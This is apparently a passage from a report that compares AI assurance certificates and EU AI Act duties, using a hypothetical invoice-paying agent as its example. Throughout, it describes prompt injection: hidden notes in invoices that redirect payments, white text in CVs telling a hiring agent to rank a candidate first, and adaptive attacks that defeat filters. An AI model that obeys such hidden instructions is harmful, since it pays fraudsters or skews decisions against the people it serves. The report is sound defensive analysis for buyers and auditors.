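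Every certificate must also include a statement that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". A builder can advertise its certified management system, but it cannot put an ISO/IEC 42001 mark on the invoice agent. A separate product scheme can use the certificate to avoid repeating work. In October 2026 BSI, a British certification body, launched schemes that cover language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

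### Conforming with an agent that is easy to hijack

The standard requires a company to assess its AI risks, choose how to treat them and have management approve whatever risk remains. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A builder could satisfy it as follows:

1. The builder's risk assessment includes hidden instructions in invoices. The team rates the risk as moderate.
2. The team adds a filter and sets a target that fewer than 5 percent of hostile test invoices may lead to a wrongful payment.
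3. An engineer takes 40 attacks from a public list and tries each one. One succeeds, which is a rate of 2.5 percent.
4. The product director signs a document accepting the remaining risk, and the team schedules another test for the following year.

The auditors would find a risk assessment, a treatment plan, a test result within the target and a signature, and could reasonably conclude that the management system works. But a tester who tailored the attacks to this agent might succeed most of the time, as NIST's testers did.

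An auditor who knew of NIST's experiment might ask why the engineer used only old attacks. The builder could answer that the engineer followed its procedure, which calls for a public list. To record a failure, the auditor would need to show that the procedure doesn't meet a requirement of the standard, and the standard sets no minimum number of attacks or maximum success rate.

The builder could even have measured a hijack rate of 30 percent, and its management could have accepted the remaining risk because customers review payments, provided the builder's own risk criteria allow this. Auditors are more likely to catch a builder that never considered hostile invoices, or one that promised a yearly test and forgot to run it.

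### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST, a US organisation best known for security certification in healthcare, has more specific requirements for AI. Version 11.9 of its framework adds coverage of agentic AI, and the assessment now has 55 AI-specific requirements covering more than a dozen threats, as Catugal (2026) reported in late October in *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates*. The earlier specification, for version 11.4, lists up to 44 AI security requirements and 13 threats, including prompt injection and "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system has more power to act than it should.

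A company can get the AI certificate only by adding the AI requirements to one of HITRUST's general security assessments, which are the e1, i1 and r2. The AI certificate lasts as long as the general one, which is one year for an e1 or i1 and two years for an r2. In December 2026, a buyer could therefore receive a two-year certificate from early 2025 that is still valid but was issued before the framework covered agents. The buyer should check the framework version as well as the expiry date.

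The certificate is for companies that provide a deployed AI system. The invoice agent's builder could get one if it runs the agent as a service, but the manufacturer could not get one just for using the agent. HITRUST doesn't certify software that a company has built but not installed. If a supplier takes part in HITRUST's sharing programme, a builder can rely on the supplier's HITRUST results, which could fully cover 4 of the original 44 requirements and partly cover 21.

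An external assessor examines the evidence and scores the controls. HITRUST's own staff then check that the scores fit the assessor's test results, according to a certification letter HITRUST issued to IBM. The buyer can receive the certification letter and report. According to Catugal, HITRUST now also offers a service that sends watermarked reports directly to recipients, which makes the reports harder to forge.

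The requirements cover untrusted content better than the SOC 2 criteria do. The builder must filter inputs from all sources, "including attachments", before they reach the model, so an assessor can check that invoices pass through the filter. The builder must also run security assessments, such as red-teaming, at least once a year and before it deploys a new model or significantly changed infrastructure. But the builder arranges this testing itself, and the external assessor checks a sample of the reports to confirm that the tests took place, covered threats specific to AI and led to suitable fixes.

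HITRUST's specification gives data poisoning and model inversion as examples of threats to include in these tests. It does not set the number of hostile documents to use or the maximum share of attacks that may succeed. It also lets a company earn the certificate with some deficiencies. Bright Defense's *HITRUST CSF v11.8.0 Adds AI And Compliance Mappings* (2026) gives the pass mark for the simpler version of the AI assessment as an average control maturity score of 83. Bright Defense sells help with such assessments. If all 55 requirements counted equally, a builder with full marks on 46 and zero on the other nine would average 83.6, which is above the pass mark, and those nine could include the input filter and the red-teaming. HITRUST may have other rules that would stop such a builder from passing.

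In May 2026, HITRUST also published a mapping to OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. Companies can choose whether to add it to their assessment (HITRUST, 2026), so the certificate alone doesn't show that an assessor used it.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme uses the AI Controls Matrix and has two levels. Level 1 is a self-assessment in which the builder answers a questionnaire about the controls in the matrix. The Alliance publishes the answers in an online registry, and the builder is supposed to update them every year. No outside auditor checks the answers against the builder's systems.

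Level 2 involves an outside auditor but can still rest partly on self-assessment. When the Alliance launched the programme in October 2025, Level 2 combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for which a certification body audits the management system, with a questionnaire that had passed the Alliance's automated scoring. The scoring tool assesses the written answers but cannot check them against the invoice agent itself. A buyer who sees "Level 2" should therefore ask which controls in the matrix an auditor has examined, since the answers about sandboxes and agent boundaries may be the builder's self-assessment.

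Even a self-assessment has some value because its answers are public and fairly specific. The manufacturer can copy the important ones into its contract and hold the builder to them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise buyers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate, look for gaps relevant to their own use, and raise any concerns.

### Why these documents are still worth having

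If the builder doesn't fix a known flaw in a server, an attacker might break in and change the bank details of the manufacturer's suppliers. The agent would then pay the wrong account even if its model ignored every hidden instruction. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says the 2022 points of focus emphasise promptly identifying, testing and approving software patches. They also emphasise that nobody should approve or test their own changes, which would make it harder for one engineer to switch off the payment system's account check unnoticed.

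How a builder handles incidents matters because a criminal can reuse a fraudulent invoice that works. Suppose a criminal sends the same invoice to 200 of the builder's customers, 40 a day. If the builder learns of the first wrongful payment within a day and disables automatic payments for everyone, the 160 customers who haven't yet received the invoice are protected from it. HITRUST requires companies to include AI-specific threats in their incident plans and exercises, and to feed logs and alerts from their AI systems into their monitoring tools. If a certified company has a security event, its notice to HITRUST must cover the cause, the scope and any link to a failed control, according to Frazier & Deeter's *HITRUST Assessment Handbook v1.2*.

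These arrangements also make it harder for a builder to claim nobody was responsible. HITRUST requires companies to assign human accountability for what their AI systems do, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires management to approve the remaining risk. If the invoice agent is hijacked, investigators can find out who accepted the 5 percent target and what that person knew at the time.

It is harder to show that certification prevents losses. HITRUST told Catugal that 99.62 percent of its certified environments did not report a breach in 2025. The figure depends on companies noticing and reporting their breaches, and companies that seek certification may already be more careful than others. It also covers all kinds of certified environments, and few of them may have included an agent that could make payments.

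HITRUST acknowledges in *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* that a control can also work as intended and still fail to stop a new attack. HITRUST reviews its requirements against the techniques attackers use, and it put the AI assessment's threat coverage at over 97 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That figure measures how well the requirements address known techniques, not the share of attacks that a certified agent would resist. In July, HITRUST was revising its requirements on finding vulnerabilities, monitoring and incident response because attackers can use AI to exploit flaws faster.

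### What the buyer of the invoice agent learns

| Document | Who examines the evidence | What the buyer receives | How long it lasts | Tests with hostile invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Accounting firm | Opinion on the system description and the design of controls on one date | No expiry date; buyers usually expect a new report each year | Only if the builder has made them one of its controls |
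| SOC 2 Type II | Accounting firm | The same, plus an opinion on how controls worked over a period, with test results | As above | As above; the accountant checks records of the tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Certificate for the management system | Three years, with yearly surveillance | The builder decides on the tests and the target |
| HITRUST AI security certification | External assessor, then HITRUST | Certification letter and report | One or two years | The builder arranges security tests at least yearly; the assessor samples the reports |
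| STAR for AI Level 1 | The builder | Published questionnaire | Yearly update | The builder describes its own testing |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Certification body for the management system; automated scoring of the questionnaire | Registry entry, certificate and questionnaire | Depends on the underlying certificate | No independent attack test |

Suppose the builder sends the manufacturer all of these, and one of the builder's engineers switched off the account check in March. A Type I report dated in February would not reveal this, because it predates the change. A Type II report that covers March could, if the builder had listed the check as a control and the accountant's sample included the change. But if two engineers had approved the change, the accountant might find no exception, because the approval control had worked.

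The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show the manufacturer that the builder has a process for deciding whether to switch off such a check, but not whether the builder's decision was sensible. The Level 1 questionnaire might still list the check as active, because the builder filled it in before March.

The HITRUST certificate would give the manufacturer the best reason to expect that the builder filters invoices and has tested the agent for AI-specific weaknesses. HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* argues that broad assurance reports may not reveal problems with agent permissions or prompt manipulation. HITRUST is promoting its own certificate, but an ordinary SOC 2 report would indeed leave the manufacturer unsure about both problems.

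The manufacturer needs the builder's latest red-team report to learn whether the agent would pay an account named in white text. The builder may be reluctant to share the report because it could contain attacks that still work. The builder could let the manufacturer's security staff read it under a confidentiality agreement, or remove the wording of the attacks and leave the number of attempts, the results and the version tested.

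## AIUC-1, a certificate for the agent itself

Even with the builder's red-team report, the manufacturer would be relying on tests the builder designed. AIUC-1 is a private standard that requires outsiders to attack the agent before it can receive a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup founded by people from Anthropic, launched it in July 2025. The company also sells insurance for AI agents, and much of the argument over AIUC-1 is about whether that makes its certificates more or less trustworthy.

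In July 2026, AIUC responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reproduces the AIUC-1 requirements and explains who does what. AIUC-1 applies to "identified agentic systems", so a certificate covers a particular agent, not the company that makes it.

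### 51 requirements in six domains

The July 15, 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six domains: accountability (15), safety (12), security (10), data and privacy (8), reliability (4) and society (2). The January version had 49, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) notes that the January revision introduced controls for voice agents. AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, so two certified agents may have met different requirements, and a buyer should ask which release the auditor used.

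Each requirement contains controls, and their number depends on how you count them. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for an AIUC-1 support service, gives 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The July release has about 120 items under "Control shoulds" and 66 under "Control mays", but AIUC seems to combine several items into one numbered control.

AIUC-1 appears to use "should" for mandatory controls, whereas most standards use it for controls a company can ignore. The controls that AIUC elsewhere calls supplemental, such as human approval for sensitive tools, all use "may" instead, which supports this reading. Some whole requirements are also optional, including C007, on flagging high-risk outputs for human review, and C009, on letting users pause or redirect the agent. An invoice agent could therefore earn the certificate without a person approving any payment.

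### The controls on untrusted content

Five requirements matter most for an agent that reads outside documents.

| Requirement | What the builder should do | What the builder may add |
|---|---|---|
| B001, third-party testing of adversarial robustness | Define a taxonomy of attacks; test at least quarterly; keep secure records; assign owners and deadlines for fixes | Align the tests with its other security testing |
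| B002, detecting adversarial input | Set alerts for injection patterns; log and escalate incidents; review detection quarterly | Detect attacks before the model processes the input |
| B005, real-time input filtering | Run automated moderation on inputs before they reach the model | Measure the filter's errors; log what it flags; document the thresholds |
| B006, preventing unauthorised agent actions | Restrict the services the agent can reach; set alerts for attempts to exceed the limits | Use sandboxes; check each tool call against a policy before it runs |
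| D003, restricting unsafe tool calls | Allow only approved tools; validate parameters; enforce rate limits and transaction caps; log tool calls | Require human approval for sensitive actions; review patterns of use |

B001 lists several kinds of test, including prompt injection, jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) and simulated malicious tool calls. It does not distinguish indirect from direct prompt injection, so a tester could satisfy the wording by typing hostile messages into a chat window, without trying a hostile invoice. It also does not set a number of attempts or require attacks adapted to the agent's defences, which made the difference between 11 and 81 percent in NIST's experiment. Its example of a taxonomy to draw on is the 2023 edition of NIST's, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition elsewhere in the same filing.

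A companion requirement, D004, is more useful for the invoice agent. It requires outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months, including whether any execute unauthorised actions. A tester could count wrongful payments in these tests, since a payment is a tool call.

The wording of B005 suits chat messages better than invoices. Its optional items include giving users feedback on blocked inputs and logging flagged "prompts", while HITRUST's equivalent requirement also mentions attachments. Moderation tools mostly look for abusive or dangerous content, so they may miss a polite note about a supplier's new bank account. A builder could run every employee's message through a moderation service, leave the invoice text unfiltered, and argue that it had met B005.

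Under B002, the builder can detect an attack after the model has already acted on it, because detecting it beforehand is optional. Late detection can still be useful. For example, if payments go out in a nightly run and an alert arrives within the hour, an employee can still cancel the transfer.

B006 does little to prevent the wrongful payment, because the agent has permission to use the service that the payment goes through. D003 comes closest to protecting the money. A payment's parameters are its amount and destination, and a builder that validates the destination against the supplier database would defeat the hidden note. But a builder that only checks the number of digits in the account number has also validated a parameter. D003 also requires transaction caps but gives no amount, so caps of $5,000 and $500,000 both comply.

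A sixth requirement, C006, covers the agent's output. Builders must block unsafe web addresses and label untrusted or third-party content before showing it to users. Blocking unsafe addresses is directly relevant to EchoLeak, though Microsoft's own filter for outside links failed to prevent it.

In its mapping of its controls to the Board's practices, AIUC labels several requirements optional, but not B001, B006 or D003. The mapping leaves out B002 and B005, so a buyer who cares about filtering should look up their current designations in AIUC's online registry.

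### Where documents are enough

For D003, AIUC lists tool authorisation settings, configured limits and records of tool calls as evidence. These come from the running system and are harder to embellish than a policy document. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that audits against the standard, says AIUC-1 requires the auditor to review production code, configuration and logs.

Other controls let the builder rely more on paperwork. F001, on preventing the use of AI for cyberattacks, lets the builder "implement or document" guardrails, and the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind the safety and society domains, which include C006, because documentation alone can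 satisfy controls there.

### One certification, from scope to certificate

The work is divided between an outside auditor, who assesses the controls, and AIUC, which attacks the agent. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes the stages. For the invoice agent they might go like this:

1. The builder and the auditor define the scope. They write down the model version, the sources of invoices, the supplier database, and the email and payment tools.
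2. The auditor collects evidence and identifies gaps. Suppose the payment system caps single payments but not the daily total. The builder adds a daily limit before the technical tests begin.
3. AIUC tests the agent for prompt injection, unsafe tool use and data leaks, along with problems unrelated to attackers, such as invented facts. The builder repairs what the tests uncover.
4. The auditor evaluates all the evidence against the requirements and writes the final report.
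5. AIUC reviews the materials and issues the certificate.

AIUC repeats the technical tests quarterly, and the audit of controls is annual.

The repairs in the third stage give the builder a safer agent, but they make the test result harder to interpret. Suppose AIUC tries 500 hostile invoices and 20 succeed. The builder adjusts its filter to catch those 20, AIUC runs the same 500 again, and none succeeds. If 500 new, independent attacks had all failed, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.6 percent. The rerun doesn't support that limit, because the builder adjusted the filter using attacks from the same set. AIUC would have to write new attacks for the second round, and a buyer should ask whether it did.

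Sensiba advertises that it helps organisations "assess, strengthen, and certify" their agents. Pointing out a missing daily limit is ordinary auditing, but if the auditor also designed the limit, it would later be assessing its own work. A buyer could reasonably ask whether the auditor follows the rules that restrict ISO/IEC 42001 certification bodies from advising their clients.

### No published pass mark

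None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. The only percentage in the July text is a 10 percent change in evaluation performance, given as an example of a change that needs formal approval. AIUC may apply limits when deciding whether to issue a certificate, but a manufacturer cannot tell from the published requirements whether an agent hijacked once in 200 attempts would pass.

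AIUC's advice to financial regulators is better than this. AIUC recommends that an evidence package for a high-risk system include the test methods, acceptance criteria, limitations and results, and that the assurance record identify open findings. A manufacturer could quote that list when it asks the builder for the report.

Certified companies publish much less detail. KPMG (2026) announced on August 27 that aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the tests identified no critical or major vulnerabilities. They may have found minor ones, and the announcement doesn't define the difference between minor and major.

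The number of tests is also less impressive than it sounds. Even if all 900 were independent prompt injections and all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 0.33 percent. But the 900 also covered hallucinations, content safety and conversations about high-risk subjects. If a third of them were injections, the upper limit would be 1 percent. Sensiba describes "thousands of adversarial prompts" before a certificate is issued, so the number of tests may vary widely between agents.

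### AIUC accredits its own auditors

AIUC itself accredits the audit firms for AIUC-1, whereas accreditation normally comes from an oversight body with no stake in the scheme. Sensiba held provisional accreditation during a witness audit, in which the accreditor watches the firm carry out a real audit. Sensiba (2026) announced that the firm became fully accredited in November.

ANAB, the American body that accredits certification bodies, does not accredit AIUC-1 auditors, though some accounts say it does. The mistake is understandable because Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor, was also the first certification body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and Sensiba got the same accreditation in May 2025. ANAB has therefore examined both firms' competence to audit management systems. This gives buyers some reassurance about the firms, but the accreditation does not cover how well they audit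 agents under AIUC's rules.

Besides these two, Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as AIUC-1 auditors. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers what it calls the operational controls audit, which covers a company's governance, policies, processes and controls. A builder that hires BSI still goes to AIUC for the attack tests and the certificate.

### Who has the certificate

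Certified products include the legal tool Harvey, the customer-service agent Fin, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. The accounting software company BlackLine is the most relevant to the invoice agent. In *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported on November 18 that BlackLine describes itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified. A platform can contain many agents, so a customer would want to know which ones AIUC tested and whether any could move money when tested.

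Companies' announcements tend to blur the difference between certifying an agent and certifying the company behind it. KPMG's headline is about the firm, but the certificate covers aIQ Capture. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says a certificate demonstrates that "an organization takes AI governance seriously", which is closer to the purpose of ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC also has a consortium of security executives who help shape the standard. Schellman put its membership at more than 60 in an early announcement, and by August KPMG put it at more than 250. Membership is a sign of interest among large companies, but the number that refuse to buy an agent without the certificate would be stronger evidence.

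On June 30 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies on its STAR Registry could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their listings once they were certified. Without the mark, a listing might rest on a questionnaire the company filled in itself. Judging by the announcement, the Alliance does no further assessment before displaying the mark. It also contributed to the standard, so the listing is not an independent endorsement.

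Other organisations have more than one role as well. Fieldguide, whose software supports AIUC-1 audits, earned the certificate for its own agents in May. KPMG joined the consortium when it announced its certificate, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with the firm. These roles overlap partly because, in a field this new, the people who know enough to write a standard are often the ones who will sell services based on it. But buyers will find it hard to get an opinion on AIUC-1 from someone with nothing to gain.

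### The joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC's most important endorsement is probably its partnership with the AICPA, which the two organisations announced on October 19. The result combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

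The two parts cover different weaknesses. If two of the builder's engineers approved switching off the payment system's account check, a SOC 2 accountant might find no exception, but AIUC's next round of test attacks could trigger a payment to an unlisted account. Attack tests would not reveal that the builder never removes former employees' access to its servers, which a SOC 2 audit ordinarily checks.

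Many purchasing departments already ask for SOC 2, so the joint offering could bring AIUC-1 to buyers who have never heard of it. Those buyers may also think it means more than it does. A buyer needs to check that the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate cover the same product, since a company can have a report for its whole cloud service and a certificate for only one agent that runs on it.

### Scope and the choice of auditor

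Zeltser first objects that the standard leaves the term "AI agent" undefined. A vendor can therefore choose for itself which of its products to call agents and which of those to put forward for certification. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and deployment are in scope. The builder could certify a version of the invoice agent that prepares payments for an employee to release, then sell a version that releases them itself. The manufacturer would see the same product name on the certificate and the contract.

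The requirements and controls in the July release still do not define an agent, although AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board that month. It also proposed a separate definition of an "agentic system", which covers the prompts, tools, permissions, human oversight and deployment environment around the agent. AIUC could answer much of the objection by requiring every certificate to describe all of these.

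AIUC acknowledged in its filing to the Board that provider-level certifications do not by themselves show that a customer has configured and controlled a particular use appropriately, and that certification should not imply "a guarantee of safety". The filing is a better guide for buyers than the company's publicity, which is less careful. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), Dattani said auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

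The second objection is that the vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser points out that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC's division of labour limits the damage, because a lenient auditor cannot make the attack tests easier. But the auditor can still accept a weak transaction cap, or overlook a second route to the payment system that AIUC's testers never learned about.

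### One company at every stage

Zeltser considers his third objection, AIUC's conflicts of interest, the most consequential. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts at every step, and compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the rating agencies and the ratings were inflated.

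Even if everyone at AIUC is scrupulous, there is a further problem because AIUC runs the technical evaluations for the whole scheme. If its tests miss a style of attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it, and a buyer who chose two certified products from different builders to spread the risk would have gained little. AIUC warned the Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", and disclosed its commercial interest in the same document.

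The founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If a certified agent causes a loss that AIUC has insured, AIUC loses money. The rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond defaulted. How much this difference matters depends on how the insurance works.

### What the insurer stands to lose

An insurer estimates how often an agent will cause a covered loss and how large the loss will be, then charges a premium meant to exceed the average payout. AIUC's tests and the auditor's report supply some of the information for that estimate. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the company's fundraising, describes an underwriter pricing jailbreaks, hallucinations and data leaks into the premium.

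With a $5,000 cap on each payment, the earlier calculation put the invoice agent's expected loss at no more than $3,600 a year for one manufacturer. If the builder has 200 such customers, their combined expected loss is at most $720,000 a year, and the premiums for a policy covering all of them would have to exceed that amount to be sure of covering it. But one successful fraudulent invoice could reach every customer in the same week and cost $1 million, or $10 million if the cap were $50,000. The insurer would therefore have good reason to require low transaction caps, and might limit what it pays for any single event. Low caps also protect the manufacturer, so in this respect the insurer's interests fit the manufacturer's better than the published standard does, because D003 doesn't specify the size of the cap.

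An agent can be certified under AIUC-1 without anyone being insured. The standard requires the builder to plan for security breaches with outside support "as needed", and mentions insurers as one example, alongside lawyers and public relations firms. If the builder does have a policy, the manufacturer needs to know whom it pays and for what. A policy that covers the builder's legal liability would compensate the manufacturer only if the builder was responsible for the loss. A policy might also cover losses from hidden instructions but exclude those from plain forgeries. Neely suggests that company directors ask who underwrites an agent and what the exclusions are.

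### When the founders' reply holds

Suppose AIUC is deciding whether to certify a weak agent. Let *f* be what it earns from the certification, *q* the chance that the builder also buys AIUC's insurance, *L* the extra insured loss to be expected from the weakness, and *s* the share of that loss that AIUC bears itself. Leaving its reputation aside, refusing is the profitable choice only if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *f*.

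If every certified builder buys a policy and AIUC bears the whole loss, an expected loss of $400,000 outweighs a fee of, say, $50,000. But insurers often pass much of their risk to other insurers. If one certified builder in four buys a policy and AIUC keeps 20 percent of the risk, its expected loss falls to $20,000, which is less than the fee, so certifying the weak agent is profitable. These figures are invented. An outsider would need the real values of *q* and *s* to judge the reply, and a buyer could ask AIUC for them.

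The formula also leaves out the premium. An insurer that finds a weakness can charge more instead of refusing cover, and still make money if it sets the price correctly. The pressure on the builder then comes from the price. Two agents with the same certificate could have very different premiums, so the manufacturer would learn more from the builder's insurance quote than from the certificate.

AIUC's reputation gives it an opposing incentive to certify carefully, because a widely reported theft through a certified agent would make every later certificate harder to sell, whether or not AIUC had insured the loss. The rating agencies also had reputations to protect, so this incentive helps but is hardly decisive.

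Claims data could settle some of this, but there appears to be no public record of claims on AIUC's policies. A useful record would give the number of insured agents, the claims and payouts each year, and the agents' test results at certification. If agents with better results had fewer claims, that would be evidence that the tests measure something that matters in real use. Figures for similar uncertified agents would also help, although builders that seek certification may already be more careful.

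Such data will take years to accumulate. Suppose AIUC insures 50 agents and each has a 2 percent chance of a claim in a year. The chance of a year with no claims is 0.98^50, or 36 percent. If certification had halved each agent's risk, it would be 61 percent. A first year without claims would therefore be unsurprising whether or not certification had reduced the risk.

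## Where the law requires an assessment

Builders seek AIUC-1 and the other certificates described so far because customers or insurers ask for them. Two European Union laws also require a builder to assess its product before selling it. Both usually let the builder do the assessment itself. The law that deals directly with attacks on AI does not cover the invoice agent.

### Which agents are high-risk under the AI Act

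The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models. Among finished AI systems, such as agents, only those classed as "high-risk" have to meet the act's security requirements. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, which for the invoice agent is the builder.

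An agent can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. The product route applies to products such as lifts and medical devices that EU product law requires a third party to assess. It covers AI that is a safety component of such a product or is itself the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July and narrowed this route. AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

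The purpose route matters more for office agents. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and deciding who receives public benefits. The list is based on harm to people's safety and rights, not a company's own financial losses. Paying suppliers isn't on it, so an agent that does this isn't high-risk even if it can send $50,000 to a stranger. An agent that ranks applicants for a warehouse job is high-risk, and the invoice agent probably would be too if it also rated the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers.

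A recruitment tool, such as a hiring agent, may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a recruiter makes the final choice, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026).

The act exempts some systems that have no material influence on decisions. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives classifying documents and reorganising information as examples. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. An agent that moves job applications from a shared mailbox to the HR department's folder could therefore qualify, unless it also scores the applicants.

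These interpretations come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on May 19, 2026. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines are not law, but the authorities that enforce the act will use them as a starting point. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also covers linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. A builder would therefore struggle to avoid the rules by having one agent read CVs and another rank them.

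A customer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If the manufacturer buys an agent to triage email and then uses it to rank job applications that arrive, it has changed the agent's purpose. The manufacturer then becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original builder must share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give the manufacturer access for testing. A builder can avoid this obligation by clearly stating beforehand that customers may not turn the agent into a high-risk system, and many builders will presumably say so in their terms.

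### What Article 15(5) demands

Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Suppose an applicant adds a line of white text to a CV telling the screening agent to rank this candidate first. If the agent obeys, the applicant has altered its output. The employer invited the applicant to send a CV but gave nobody authority over the ranking, so the invitation does not make the change authorised.

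The article also lists attacks that a builder's measures must address "where appropriate", including poisoned training data, tampered model components and inputs designed to make the model err. The list does not name prompt injection. White text in a CV clearly fits the general requirement, but it fits the category of inputs designed to make the model err a little awkwardly, since the model may be following the text exactly as written.

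The article requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but does not specify how resilient a system has to be. Suppose the builder tests 200 CVs with hidden instructions and six of them get an unqualified applicant onto the shortlist, a rate of 3 percent. An employer then receives 2,000 applications for a job, 100 of which contain similar instructions. At the same rate, about three of those applicants would get onto the shortlist, taking nearly a third of the places if it has ten. The builder could still call the system resilient, and an authority that disagreed would have no figure in the act to cite.

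The builder may also need help from the model developer. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance the builder needs to comply. The article exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. The 2026 amendments added fines for companies that ignore these duties. The builder of a screening agent therefore has a legal basis for asking how the model behaves under attack, while the builder of the invoice agent has to negotiate for that information.

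### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the builder of a hiring agent assesses it through "internal control", without an outside assessor. The builder checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the agent as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the agent in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

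A CE mark can rest on the builder's own assessment, though a buyer could easily mistake it for a certificate. If a notified body, an assessor designated by an EU member state, took part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the mark. A screening agent's mark would normally have no number, because the builder does the assessment.

Among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require a notified body. A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Otherwise, it has to use a notified body. The other Annex III uses have no such condition, so the builder of a hiring agent can assess its own system even though there is no harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity. The Commission can later extend notified-body assessment to these uses.

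Some agents in regulated products need an outside assessment. A hospital agent that reads referral letters and recommends treatment, for example, would probably be a medical device of a class that a notified body has to assess. Under the amended Article 43(3), that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15(5). The notified body would then have to consider whether hidden text in a referral letter could change the recommendation, although the act doesn't specify how many letters to test.

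The amendments also created a list of codes describing which AI systems a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", but it only describes a technology and doesn't establish a general certification for agents. Whether an agent needs a notified body still depends on its product or purpose, so the builder of an invoice agent would have no legal reason to hire an assessor with that code.

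Self-assessment doesn't protect the builder from enforcement. Authorities can demand the documentation and fine a builder that breaches the high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). If OpenAI sold a hiring agent built on its own model, the EU's AI Office would be responsible for enforcement. An independent builder that rents the model would answer to a national authority.

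### The new dates and the missing standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amendments postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amendments came into force on July 27. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

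A builder that has lawfully sold at least one copy of its hiring agent before the December 2027 date can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, so a builder that updates its agent every month is more likely to lose it than one that leaves its agent alone. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

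Late standards are one of the main reasons for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers how a provider organises its work, so, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it does not show a buyer how often an agent obeys hidden text.

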